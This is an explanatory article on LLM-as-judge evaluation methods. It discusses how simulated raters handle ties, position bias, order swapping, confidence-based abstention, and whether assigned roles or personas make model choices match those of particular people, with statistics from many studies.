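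For the job-offer prompt, a developer could add examples of a warm and a cold reply and have the model judge each criterion in a separate run. The prompt could also state a trade-off, for example that practical help matters more than warmth when the user has a deadline. Assigning a role such as "strict reviewer" is a less direct way to try to change the weights. Either way, the developer needs evidence about what people prefer, and a handful of choices may not be enough. Pan and colleagues used up to four past choices from each of 80 people to narrow down that person's weights. This settled 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons, but the result was wrong in 16 of the 106 cases where the person had a clear preference.

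## What happens when no reply is clearly better?

A rater who knows how much weight to give warmth and practical help may still find no reply clearly better. The job-offer prompt includes a fallback rule for when replies seem equal or none is acceptable, but not for when the rater knows too little to judge.

### Equal, unacceptable or unknown

Two replies are equal if, say, both use almost the same words to advise asking the company for another week. No reply is acceptable if they all tell the user to invent a rival offer. The rater has too little information if reply A offers comfort, reply B offers a plan, and the dialogue doesn't show which the user wants.

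A developer could show either reply if the two are equal, should show neither if both are unacceptable, and in the third case might do best to ask the user. A single "tie" verdict doesn't distinguish these cases. Search Arena, a sister site of Chatbot Arena for chatbots that search the web, also has separate buttons for a tie and for two bad replies. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,103 single-question comparisons from the site. People called a tie in 20.5% of them and marked both replies as bad in another 11.4%, which is more than a third of the votes without a winner.

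Another option is to let raters select every reply they find acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with forced choice, where raters must select exactly one. Suppose 80 of 100 people find replies A and B both acceptable, 10 accept only A and 10 accept only B. If most of the 80 pick B when they have to choose, B wins easily. A model that also accepts both but picks A when forced to choose will seem to disagree with most people, even though it accepts the same replies they do.

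A forced-choice check can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge when more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether texts were toxic. The judge that scored best on the usual forced-choice check performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

### One hundred pairs under six rules

Suppose people compare chatbots X and Y on 100 dialogues. They prefer X's reply in 45, Y's in 33, and neither in 22. A simulated rater that agrees with them on all 78 dialogues where they had a preference can still produce very different overall results, depending on how it rates the other 22.

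| Rule | What happens to the 22 pairs | X's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tie and give each side half a win | 11 go to each chatbot | 56% |
| Pick at random | A coin toss settles each pair | 56% on average, usually between 51% and 61% |
| Pick the first reply | All go to X if X always comes first | 67% |
| Pick the shorter reply | 18 go to X if X is shorter in 18 of them | 63% |
| Abstain and drop the pair | Only 78 pairs remain | 57.7% |
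| Force a choice | The model's own habits settle each pair | Anywhere from 45% to 67% |

If all 22 went to Y, Y would win by 55 to 45, so the rule can change the winner as well as the margin. Calling ties lets a developer publish all three numbers (45, 33 and 22) so that others can decide how to count them. Random picks favour neither chatbot, but they look like real preferences in the data unless the software marks them. Picking the first reply works like a random pick if the software shuffles the order. Otherwise, it favours whichever chatbot the developer listed first. Picking the shorter reply favours brevity, which people may not want. The job-offer rule of picking the reply that answers the user most directly similarly adds a criterion that counts only when the others don't produce a winner.

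Abstention looks neutral in the table because the rater abstains on exactly the 22 pairs that people called ties. A real rater would also abstain on some pairs where people had a slight preference. If X tends to win narrowly and Y by a wide margin, the rater might drop 15 of X's wins and only 3 of Y's, which would erase X's lead and leave each with 30 wins.

### Changing only the rule

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a fallback rule is to change only its wording. Such tests seem to be rare, and the clearest one used résumés instead of dialogue. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare two versions of a résumé, identical except that one included a short section of additional information, such as community activities and interests. The prompt forbade, allowed or encouraged ties, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

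Seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94% of résumé pairs when ties were allowed. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they also leaned towards the one with the extra section. Forced choice also made the models appear to discriminate severely, selecting other applicants at only 0.39 times the rate of those whose résumés suggested an Anglo background. This gap disappeared when the models could call a tie.

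The résumés in each pair were nearly identical, so a tie was a reasonable choice. Chatbot replies usually differ much more, so the models would probably call far fewer ties between them. Comparable tests on dialogue are hard to find, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Models rarely call ties between dialogues

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had chatbots help simulated users find and book hotels and restaurants. The users were also language models. Each had an assigned personality, and the chatbots differed in what they knew about that personality. Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, read pairs of these dialogues and either chose the one that would leave the user more satisfied or declared a tie. Two people judged each of 175 pairs in the same way, with "About the same" as the third option.

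People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7.4% of pairs, and Gemma 4 in 0.6% (one pair out of 175). The table gives the agreement rates, with Cohen's kappa in brackets, both averaged over the two judges.

| Raters compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A judge and a person | 59.0% (0.337) | 76.3% (0.525) |
| Two people | 47.4% (0.189) | 65.1% (0.304) |

On both measures, the judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. But excluding ties removes 79 of the 350 human ratings for Gemma 4 and 94 for GPT-5-mini, and these are the cases where a simulated rater needs a fallback rule. With ties included, Gemma 4 could not have scored much above 78%, because people chose a tie 22% of the time and it almost never did.

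Making the judges call more ties would not necessarily fix this, because people rarely agreed on which pairs were ties. The published percentages imply that at least one of the two people called a tie on about 66 of the 175 pairs, and both did on only about 12. A judge could therefore call ties as often as people do, but mostly on different pairs.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found a similar shortage of ties when they had GPT-4.1 judge the Search Arena comparisons. They told the model to call a tie if both replies cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. It called a tie in 4.25% of comparisons, while people named no winner in 31.9%. Where people chose a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the same reply in 66% of cases and the other reply in nearly all the rest.

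The researchers also tried having software make the final decision. A model listed the facts that a good answer should contain and checked which ones each reply included. The software then scored both replies and called a tie if the scores were within 0.07 of each other. When people had chosen a winner, this method contradicted them less often than GPT-4.1 did (817 times against 1,102), but it also agreed with them less often (1,862 times against 2,298). When the methods did name a winner in these comparisons, they were about equally accurate, at 70% for fact-counting and 68% for GPT-4.1. Fact-counting contradicted people less often mainly because it called more ties.

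Most models can recognise a tie when the replies are identical. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare each of 4,000 replies with an identical copy. Qwen3.5-9B called a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95.8%, but a small Nemotron model from Nvidia did so only 42.3% of the time. When replies differ at all, a capable model can nearly always find a reason to prefer one, and most prompts don't state how small a difference the model should ignore. A developer could state this, for instance by telling the model to pick a winner only when most users would notice the difference, or could first ask about ties in a separate prompt, as PERSONAJUDGE does.

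### Separate scores tie too often

Scoring replies one at a time has the opposite problem, because it often produces ties. Gondara and colleagues had the same three judges rate about four replies to each of 4,000 prompts. When judges could only accept or reject a reply, two or more replies shared the top rating for 77% to 78% of prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, this still happened for 40% to 47% of prompts, because each judge used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores and strongly favoured multiples of five.

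Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured what such ties cost when a judge has to pick the best of several replies. The main measure, recovery, compares the judge's picks with random and perfect ones:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of perfect picks − quality of random picks)

If random picks have an average quality of 0.60, perfect picks 0.80 and the judge's picks 0.64, recovery is 20%, because the judge gains 0.04 of a possible 0.20 over random picking. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of replies to Chatbot Arena prompts, both by scoring each reply from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly, with ties allowed. Landesberg used reference scores supplied with the data as a proxy for true quality.

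Scoring the replies separately produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties in 3.9%. Recovery was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both replies the same score although the reference preferred one of them. Direct comparison nearly always produced a winner for these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores didn't show.

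The 61.2% figure is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply that was easy to reject. In a stricter test that had four replies per prompt and counted the computation used, however, scoring did better than comparing every pair. Direct comparison may also call too few ties, since the reference scores tied in 16.1% of comparisons between similar replies.

In a test with five judges, Landesberg found that adding reply length to the calculation broke many ties and raised recovery by an average of 2.6 percentage points. But agreement with the reference about which of two replies was better fell by 3.7 points, because the choices based on length were often wrong.

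How many ties a judge should call depends on how the verdicts will be used. Direct comparison was right 66.3% of the time when the replies differed slightly in quality and 94.1% of the time when they differed a lot. Verdicts that are right two times in three still help when comparing two chatbots over thousands of pairs, so calling every close case a tie would discard useful information. But a single such verdict is weak evidence about which reply to show a particular user.

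Repeated runs can help identify close cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each and with the order shuffled. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Each model was completely consistent on about a third of the tasks, but on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth of its verdicts went against its majority. The models kept picking winners even though the average gap between the scores they gave the two answers was at most 0.36 on a ten-point scale. Software could record a tie whenever the repeated verdicts split too evenly.

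### Position bias when the preference is weak

If a model has to name a winner and has little reason to prefer either reply, a small habit can settle the choice. Position bias is the best-studied of these habits. One can describe it in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of choosing a reply and positive numbers mean more than 50%. Let q be the model's preference for reply A over reply B, and b its lean towards whichever reply comes first. The log-odds of choosing A are then:

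A shown first: q + b

A shown second: q − b

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) measured this lean in GPT-6 Luna. The model played students with various backgrounds and tastes and chose between two tutors' answers. Its average lean towards the first answer, b, was between 0.24 and 0.48, depending on the set of students. By the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−b)), a model with no preference between the answers would choose the first one 56% to 62% of the time.

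The same lean matters much more for weak preferences than for strong ones. The researchers measured b = 0.38 for two of their five sets of students. With that value, a model that strongly prefers A (q = 2) has a 92% chance of choosing it when A comes first and 83% when A comes second, so A is the likely winner either way. If the model only slightly prefers A (q = 0.2), the chances are 64% and 46%, so the likely winner depends on the order.

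Models differ in which position they favour. In tests by Gondara and colleagues, DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second reply and Nemotron towards the first. The researchers also had each judge compare four replies in pairs, always showing each pair in list order. DeepSeek's overall winner was the last reply on the list in 44.6% of cases, and Nemotron's was the first in 67.5%. Without position bias, each reply should win about 25% of the time. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every judge favours the first reply.

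### Swapping the order

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the replies the second time. If the software has probabilities for both runs, it can average the log-odds of choosing A. In the example with the slight preference, the log-odds are 0.58 and −0.18. Their average, 0.20, is the model's preference without the lean. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues instead shuffled the order and ran each pair once, which takes half as many runs. This balances the lean over many pairs, but the choice in any one pair may still depend on the order.

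When a judge sees the same two replies in both orders and gives only a letter each time, its two verdicts either agree or conflict. Conflicts are common when the preference is weak, so many researchers treat them as ties. Gondara and colleagues give each side half a win. This is reasonable when there is only one judge, but a judge with a strong position bias will produce many conflicts and pull every chatbot's share of wins towards 50%, which makes shares from different judges hard to compare.

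Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, pick a winner at random when the verdicts conflict. They run knockout tournaments between candidate solutions to problems in fields such as maths and chess, so one solution has to advance from each match. They let judges answer "no preference", because both solutions may be equally right or equally wrong and a forced choice would add noise. Several judges vote on each match, and "no preference" votes don't count.

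Averaging the model's probabilities over both orders keeps information that its choices alone leave out. Suppose the model gives reply A a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The choices conflict, so the pair would count as a tie, but the average of 0.675 still favours A. Puech and colleagues averaged over both orders and also over which answer was labelled "A", because GPT-6 Luna also had a smaller lean towards that letter. The model favoured the same answer in all four versions of the prompt for only about 54% of pairs. Averaging removes a constant lean, but the order can also affect particular pairs in ways that don't cancel out.

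Removing position bias does not make a judge much better at predicting people's choices. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human choices on three kinds of dialogue. Averaging over both orders of the replies raised accuracy by about one percentage point on two of them and lowered it by about two points on the third, emotional support.

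### Abstaining below a threshold

A model can also decline to judge when it isn't confident enough. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult because the model's probabilities may not match people's choices. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) and *SCOPE* (2026) describe methods that set the threshold using pairs of replies that people have already judged.

Cheng and colleagues applied a method of this kind, called conformal risk control, to open conversation. The judge's confidence is the distance between its probability for reply A and 0.5. It chooses A or B if that distance exceeds a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. To set λ, the software starts low and raises it until the judge makes few enough mistakes on n known pairs:

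(mistakes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable risk, and an abstention doesn't count as a mistake. With 299 known pairs and α at 10%, the judge may make at most 29 mistakes. The added 1 allows for the next, unseen pair. If new pairs come from the same kind of conversation as the known ones, the expected risk on them is at most 10%.

The researchers collected human choices for 1,800 pairs of replies, from 100 dialogues of each kind, and set α at 10%. The table shows the results for one judge. The last column, which divides the third by the second, is the error rate among the verdicts the judge gave.

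| Kind of dialogue | Pairs the judge decided | Wrong verdicts, out of all pairs | Wrong verdicts, out of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 81.5% | 9.4% | about 12% |
| Social chat over several sessions | 34.6% | 10.3% | about 30% |
| Dialogues from a comprehension test | 46.3% | 9.3% | about 20% |

On social chat, the judge abstained on nearly two-thirds of the pairs and was still wrong on about three in ten of the rest. The 10% limit allows this because it counts errors as a share of all pairs, including those the judge skipped. *Trust or Escalate* instead limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, which is the rate most developers would want to know. Cheng and colleagues decided more pairs within their limit by taking a majority vote over several runs of the same model. This method decided 97.3% of pairs for emotional support but still only 49.5% for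 social chat.

Cheng and colleagues left out the pairs that people had called ties, so their results don't show whether the judge would have abstained on those. Puech and colleagues found some evidence that a judge is less confident about comparisons on which people disagree. Two of the researchers judged the same 204 comparisons. They agreed with each other 55% of the time when GPT-6 Luna gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7, and 82% of the time when it gave the maximum of 0.9. The low-confidence group had only 38 comparisons, and one of the two researchers had written the student profiles.

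Low confidence doesn't show whether the replies are equal or the rater is missing information. For factual questions, a judge can look for the missing information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an unsure judge search the web and try again, and it abstained only if it was still unsure. In one test with a 20% limit on errors, the judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts without a search. The rater of the job-offer replies could search for what similar jobs pay, but it couldn't learn that way whether this user wants comfort or a plan.

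## How much does an assigned role change the choice?

Prompt writers often give a simulated rater a functional role, such as strict reviewer, lenient teacher, safety officer, lay user or expert, to influence its choices. A role is quicker to write than a list of criteria, but the model must infer what someone in that role would prefer. In published tests, the effect of the role ranges from almost nothing to a reversal of the overall result. It tends to be small for strong models when the question has a correct answer, and it can be very large when both replies are acceptable and the role prompt describes what the person likes.

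### What a role could change

In the logistic model of a judge's choices, a role could change the weights. Suppose reply A is warmer than reply B but less specific, and a judge without a role gives warmth a weight of 0.5 and specificity a weight of 0.9. Then s = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the judge chooses A with a probability of 40%. If the role of a supportive friend changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.6, s becomes 0.6 and the probability rises to 65%, so A becomes the more likely choice.

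Suppose A also contains a factual error, and accuracy has a weight of 3 with or without the role. That lowers s by 3, to −3.4 without the role and −2.4 with it, so A's chances are 3% and 8%. The role still adds 1 to s, but B is very likely to win either way. A test in which one reply is plainly wrong therefore reveals little about how a role affects choices between acceptable replies.

A role could also change how good a reply must be before the judge accepts it. Let q be the quality the judge sees in a reply and t its threshold, and let the log-odds of accepting the reply be q − t. If q is 1 for A and 0.4 for B, a lenient teacher with t = −1 accepts A 88% of the time and B 80% of the time. A strict reviewer with t = 2 accepts them 27% and 17% of the time. But if the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in quality, which is 0.6 for both judges, each picks A 65% of the time.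 In the job-offer prompt, strictness alone would produce more answers of N (no reply is acceptable) without changing the preference between A and B. But a "strict" role prompt usually lists what to be strict about, and that can change the weights too.

The model may also assume different knowledge depending on its role. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) describe two model judges that played users with a login problem and received the same generic troubleshooting guide. The judge playing a chief technology officer scored the guide 0.4 out of 1 because it ignored the error code the user had mentioned, while the judge playing a student gave it 0.8 for clear instructions.

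Finally, a role may change nothing, either because the model already judges that way or because the rest of the prompt settles the matter.

### Questions with a correct answer

*SLMJury*, published in June 2026, includes a large test of functional roles. Five small models each judged whether a student's answer was correct by comparing it with the known correct answer. They did this without a role and in six roles: a highly critical academic reviewer, a supportive teacher, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor, and a judge of helpfulness. Each role was a short paragraph placed before the usual instructions.

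Every setting involved 64,824 judgements, covering the answers of two "students", also language models, to 32,412 questions in maths, science and general reasoning. The researchers ran the test twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens for a quick verdict and once with up to 8,192 tokens for written reasoning. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge | Quick verdict, no role | Quick verdict, six roles | With reasoning, no role | With reasoning, six roles |
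|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 76.6% to 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.3% to 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% | 86.7% to 87.8% | 87.6% | 75.7% to 87.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 88.4% to 89.7% | 87.8% | 87.7% to 88.0% |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 89.3% to 89.9% | 87.2% | 85.9% to 87.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 89.3% to 89.4% | 87.9% | 87.8% to 88.2% |

When Qwen3-14B gave quick verdicts, its accuracy differed by only 0.08 percentage points between the best and worst roles, or about 50 of 64,824 judgements. LLaMA-3.1-8B was much less stable, and the supportive teacher role lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, or about 6,600 extra mistakes. That role prompt called for partial credit and tolerance of minor errors, although the task was still to check the final answer. The researchers suggest that the weaker model began to judge whether the attempt was reasonable.

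Written reasoning widened the gap between roles for three judges and narrowed it for the other two. The largest effect in the study was on Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy with reasoning fell from 87.6% to 75.7% in the strict role. The researchers think the role led it to second-guess correct answers. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, by contrast, reasoning reduced the gap between the best and worst roles from 10.5 points to 6.2.

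Comparing roles only with each other can also miss an effect they share. All six roles raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on quick verdicts, by between 0.8 and 2.2 points. The strict and lenient roles both helped despite their opposing instructions, so the gain probably came from something all six prompts had in common. Putting any extra message before the task may have been enough. The condition without a role had no such message, and a neutral one of similar length would have made a better comparison. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays the same, because a role could correct some mistakes and introduce as many others.

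The bigger limitation for dialogue is that the judges were given the correct answer. Like the factual error in the worked example, it carries so much weight that a modest change elsewhere rarely matters. Models also scored summaries and conversations, but without assigned roles. Qwen3-14B's stability is reassuring for anyone who uses a model to mark answers, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the same job-offer reply when assigned the role of a strict reviewer as when assigned that of a supportive teacher.

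### Questions of taste

*From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of how users informally test chatbots, examines something closer to personal taste. The researchers described four users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Language models then took each user's perspective and compared pairs of chatbots on their answers to 100 short programming problems, giving a separate verdict on each of several qualities, such as clarity and tone. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, software combined the verdicts using weights set for that user. The table shows how often the first chatbot in each pair won.

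| Chatbots compared | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |

Within each row, the judges read the same answers and only the user description changed. GPT-5.1 lost to GPT-OSS-20B almost every time when the judges chose on behalf of a beginner, and won 91% of the time when they chose on behalf of an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to write concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers. Both chatbots' answers worked more than 90% of the time, so style nearly always decided the winner. When the researchers reworded the programming problems without adding anything about the user, GPT-5.1's win rates were 6% and 93%, so ordinary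 variation in wording doesn't explain the gap.

Roles changed the choice less when the replies being compared came from the two Qwen models, perhaps because closely related models write similar replies. A role can't have much effect if the replies hardly differ in anything the person it describes would care about.

The importance weights mattered very little. When the software gave every quality the same weight, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 4% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. The role must therefore have changed the judges' verdicts on the separate qualities. For example, a short answer full of technical terms can be clear to a developer but baffling to a beginner. The worked example assumed that a role changes only the weights, but a role can also change which reply the judge considers clearer.

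The study had no condition without a role, so it can't show which of the four users the judges resemble by default. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the problems in each user's voice so that the chatbots could tell who was asking. With this change, GPT-5.1's share of choices against GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3% to 77% when the judge had the beginner's role. If a developer describes the user to the judge but not to the chatbots, the comparison partly tests which chatbot's default style suits that user.

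### The role or the instructions inside it?

The supportive teacher prompt in *SLMJury* included an instruction to give partial credit, and the beginner prompt in *From Feelings to Metrics* included a list of preferences. Because both studies combined the role with criteria, their results don't show whether the words "teacher" or "beginner" had any effect of their own.

Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, came closer to separating the effect of the role from that of the task by varying who the judge was supposed to be while keeping the task the same. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, rated how relevant documents were to search queries, first with a standard prompt and then in five roles. One role was a professional search quality rater, described in a single sentence that added no new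 criteria. Another was an expert in the query's subject. A third was someone with no connection to the subject, such as a nightclub interior designer for a query about school testing.

The models' relevance ratings mostly stayed close to those from the standard prompt. Roles made the models somewhat stricter or more lenient, or changed how much evidence they required, but didn't cause widespread switches between "relevant" and "irrelevant". The larger models ranked the search systems in much the same order whatever the role, while the smaller models' rankings varied more. If roles mainly shift strictness, they should change scores more than choices between two replies. But judging relevance to a search query is a narrower task than judging which reply someone would like, so roles could have a larger effect on dialogue.

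*SLMJury* specified strictness in the role, while *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) specifies it in the criteria. Its prompts call every judge "an impartial evaluator", and one version of the criteria makes any material error a reason to reject a reply. A developer could combine the two approaches by running the job-offer prompt in four versions: with neither a role nor criteria, with the role alone, with the criteria alone, and with both. If adding "You are a strict reviewer" changes no more verdicts than repeating the same prompt does, the role has no detectable effect and any added strictness comes from the criteria.

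### Do roles bring the model closer to real people?

A role can change many of a model's choices without making them more accurate predictions. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, the model judges clearly preferred different answers for beginners and developers, but the paper checked this against six graduate students who were also playing the roles. On problems in their original wording, the students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time and with each other 94% of the time. At least two of the model judges already agreed on each comparison used in the check, which probably raised the first figure. The results suggest that models and graduate students have similar ideas of what a beginner wants, but real beginners might disagree with both.

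Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, compared models with ordinary people by repeating three published experiments about everyday legal judgements with models in place of the participants. The models answered once as a plain assistant or with an empty prompt, and once as invented members of the public. Each invented person had a name, age, income, religion and political leaning, so the prompts contained much more than an instruction to answer as a lay person.

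In one experiment, a customer had to pay a hidden $2.99 fee after being promised no fees. The models rated on seven-point scales how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people and legally trained people had answered the same questions in the original research. Personas moved six of eight models closer to the lay answers, by an average of about 0.3 points per question. With only eight models, the result is borderline, and two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.145. Even while playing ordinary people, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium gave answers closer to those of the legally trained group than to those of the lay group.

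Personas had mixed effects in an experiment on negligence, where participants judged someone who had skipped a precaution. When the precaution was common instead of rare, people's ratings of negligence rose by 5.0 points on a 21-point scale. The models' ratings rose by 8.5 points without personas and 9.7 with them, so personas moved the models further from people. When the precaution was cheap instead of expensive, people's ratings rose by only 1.1 points. The models' ratings rose by 6.8 points without personas and by 4.4 with them, which was closer to the change in people's ratings.

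In the remaining experiment, about deception, personas mostly changed how the models used the scale. When rating how much a lie about the terms of a purchase mattered, models gave the highest score 73% of the time with an empty prompt and 42% of the time with personas. Personas made the spread of answers more like that of people, but the models still rated consent in these cases much lower than people did.

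In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) matched each simulated judge to a human participant. The participants decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false after hearing either one AI adviser or a debate between two. GPT-4o then judged the same claims after the same kind of help, with and without a description of that participant's background and beliefs about the pandemic.

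| What the judge heard | Agreement with the participant, no persona | Agreement with the participant, persona |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| A debate between two advisers | 67.9% | 66.1% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so with one adviser the persona raised the model's agreement from near chance to a kappa of roughly 0.29. In debates, the persona made no clear difference. This may be because someone who hears only one side has to fall back on prior beliefs, which the persona supplied. After hearing both sides, people and models could rely more on the arguments.

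The personas also made GPT-4o more accurate. In debates, it was right 69.8% of the time without a persona and 78.5% with a persona that the debaters could see. The participants themselves were right 70.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues see the improvement as promising for using model judges to supervise other AI systems. In a simulated rater, though, it is a kind of failure, because a faithful copy of the participants would have repeated their mistakes.

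Models given an expert role can also score differently from real experts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the role of a counselling supervisor. The models and 15 counselling experts scored the same 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, in which AI played both counsellor and client. For overall quality, the experts gave an average of about 3 out of 5, and the models gave averages between 4.1 and 4.9.

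The models' scores exceeded the experts' by different amounts for the three types of AI counsellor in the test, so the models could also choose the wrong session when comparing two. They did better on some narrower qualities. Claude Opus 4.8's scores were within 0.1 points of the experts' on partnership with the client and on encouraging the client to talk about change. Kiuchi and colleagues didn't test the models without the role, so it may have helped, but it didn't make the models rate sessions by the experts' standards.

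For the job-offer replies, the prompt "You are a career adviser" would probably make a model give more weight to the pay cut and the deadline. To find out whether the model would then choose the same reply as career advisers, researchers would have to compare its choice with theirs.

### Several roles at once

Researchers have also used roles to get a range of opinions from one model. In early work on evaluating summaries, a model compared the same two summaries in the roles of several kinds of reader. ChatEval (Chan et al., 2024) gave copies of a model different roles, such as critic and member of the general public, and had them discuss two replies before reaching a verdict. In tests, the system did worse when every copy had the same role. *SLMJury* cites ChatEval as evidence that discussion can help with open-ended judgements, although discussion lowered accuracy in its own tests of right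 and wrong answers. ChatEval's result supports giving a group of judges different roles, but it doesn't show that a model told to be a critic chooses as critics do.

Jung and Na, of the company MPhora, gave 32 judges different expertise, personalities and ways of talking. Each judge chatted with the system it was testing and then scored it. The reliability of the average score rose from 0.29 with one judge to 0.93 with 32. But reliability rose along a curve of the same shape when the judges were identical and had no persona, so much of the improvement came from averaging more conversations.

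In a separate comparison, giving the judges varied, detailed personas reduced the spread of their scores by 46% and led them to record 47% more observations per session. On average, the judges' scores differed from people's by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as people's scores differed from each other (0.20).

Judges with expert personas gave slightly lower scores than other judges, partly because they asked harder questions and received weaker answers. A role that changes the conversation can change the score even if the standard stays the same. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) found this with simulated users who talk to a chatbot before a judge scores the result. Giving the users personas raised scores by an average of 2 percentage points, which the paper attributes to longer conversations. Users without a persona stopped after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with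 7% for users with one. Isolating a role's effect on the choice requires having every role judge the same replies to the same dialogue.

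## Can a description of a person make the model choose as that person would?

The role prompt for the job-offer replies could assign a persona instead of a job such as career adviser. It could begin "You are a 58-year-old electrician from Ohio, married, with two grown children," with the aim of making the model choose the reply that this person would choose. A description can help only as far as it predicts choices. If electricians in their fifties differ from each other as much as they differ from everyone else, even a model that knew all about electricians could not predict which reply this one would choose.

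Even when groups differ, telling the model which group a person belongs to may not improve its predictions. Suppose that 70% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer reply B to reply A, and that the groups are the same size. A rater that always picks B is right 65% of the time. A rater that is given each person's age should still pick B every time, so it does no better. If only 30% of older people prefer B, the rater can pick A for them and be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for always picking B.

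### How much a description predicts

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit for ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The raters had also given personal details such as age, gender and race, and in some datasets their views and habits. Hu and Collier estimated that these details explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings (R²), depending on the dataset. Differences between the texts explained far more, up to about 70%. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, by contrast, personal details explained 72% of the variation in how people voted.

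An R² of 10% improves individual predictions very little. The typical error is multiplied by √(1 − R²), so an error of 1 point on a rating scale falls to 0.95 points. With an R² of 72%, it would fall to 0.53 points.

Hu and Collier then put the details into prompts. On 21 questions from the election survey, the models predicted people's answers better when the details explained more of the variation. One of the best models captured about 81% of what a regression could explain. When the details explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often captured almost nothing. On the text ratings, personas had mixed effects. GPT-4's kappa with individual raters rose from 0.12 to 0.20 for irony but fell from 0.24 to 0.20 in one toxicity dataset. Personas helped most on texts where people disagreed often but only slightly, because a persona might move a model's rating from 3 to 4 but rarely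 from 0 to 4.

The regression added up the effect of each detail separately and left out the effects of combinations of details, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher. None of the datasets contained choices between chatbot replies.

The models of 2024 may not have learned how groups differ. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama 3 8B on 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. One version was given only the text, another was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given the text and an ID number for each rater. On new texts rated by people from the training data, the demographic details helped, but the ID numbers helped much more. On ratings by people who weren't in the training data, the demographic details added almost nothing.

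Among familiar raters, the details helped mainly with those whose combination of details was unique. The model could use "a woman, 55 to 64, with a college degree" as if it were an ID number, and learn how that one woman rated texts. For combinations that many raters shared, the details gave no consistent benefit. Orlikowski and colleagues think this may be due less to the limits of models than to the small effect demographics have on most ratings of text. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites similar evidence that individuals often differ more than demographic groups do.

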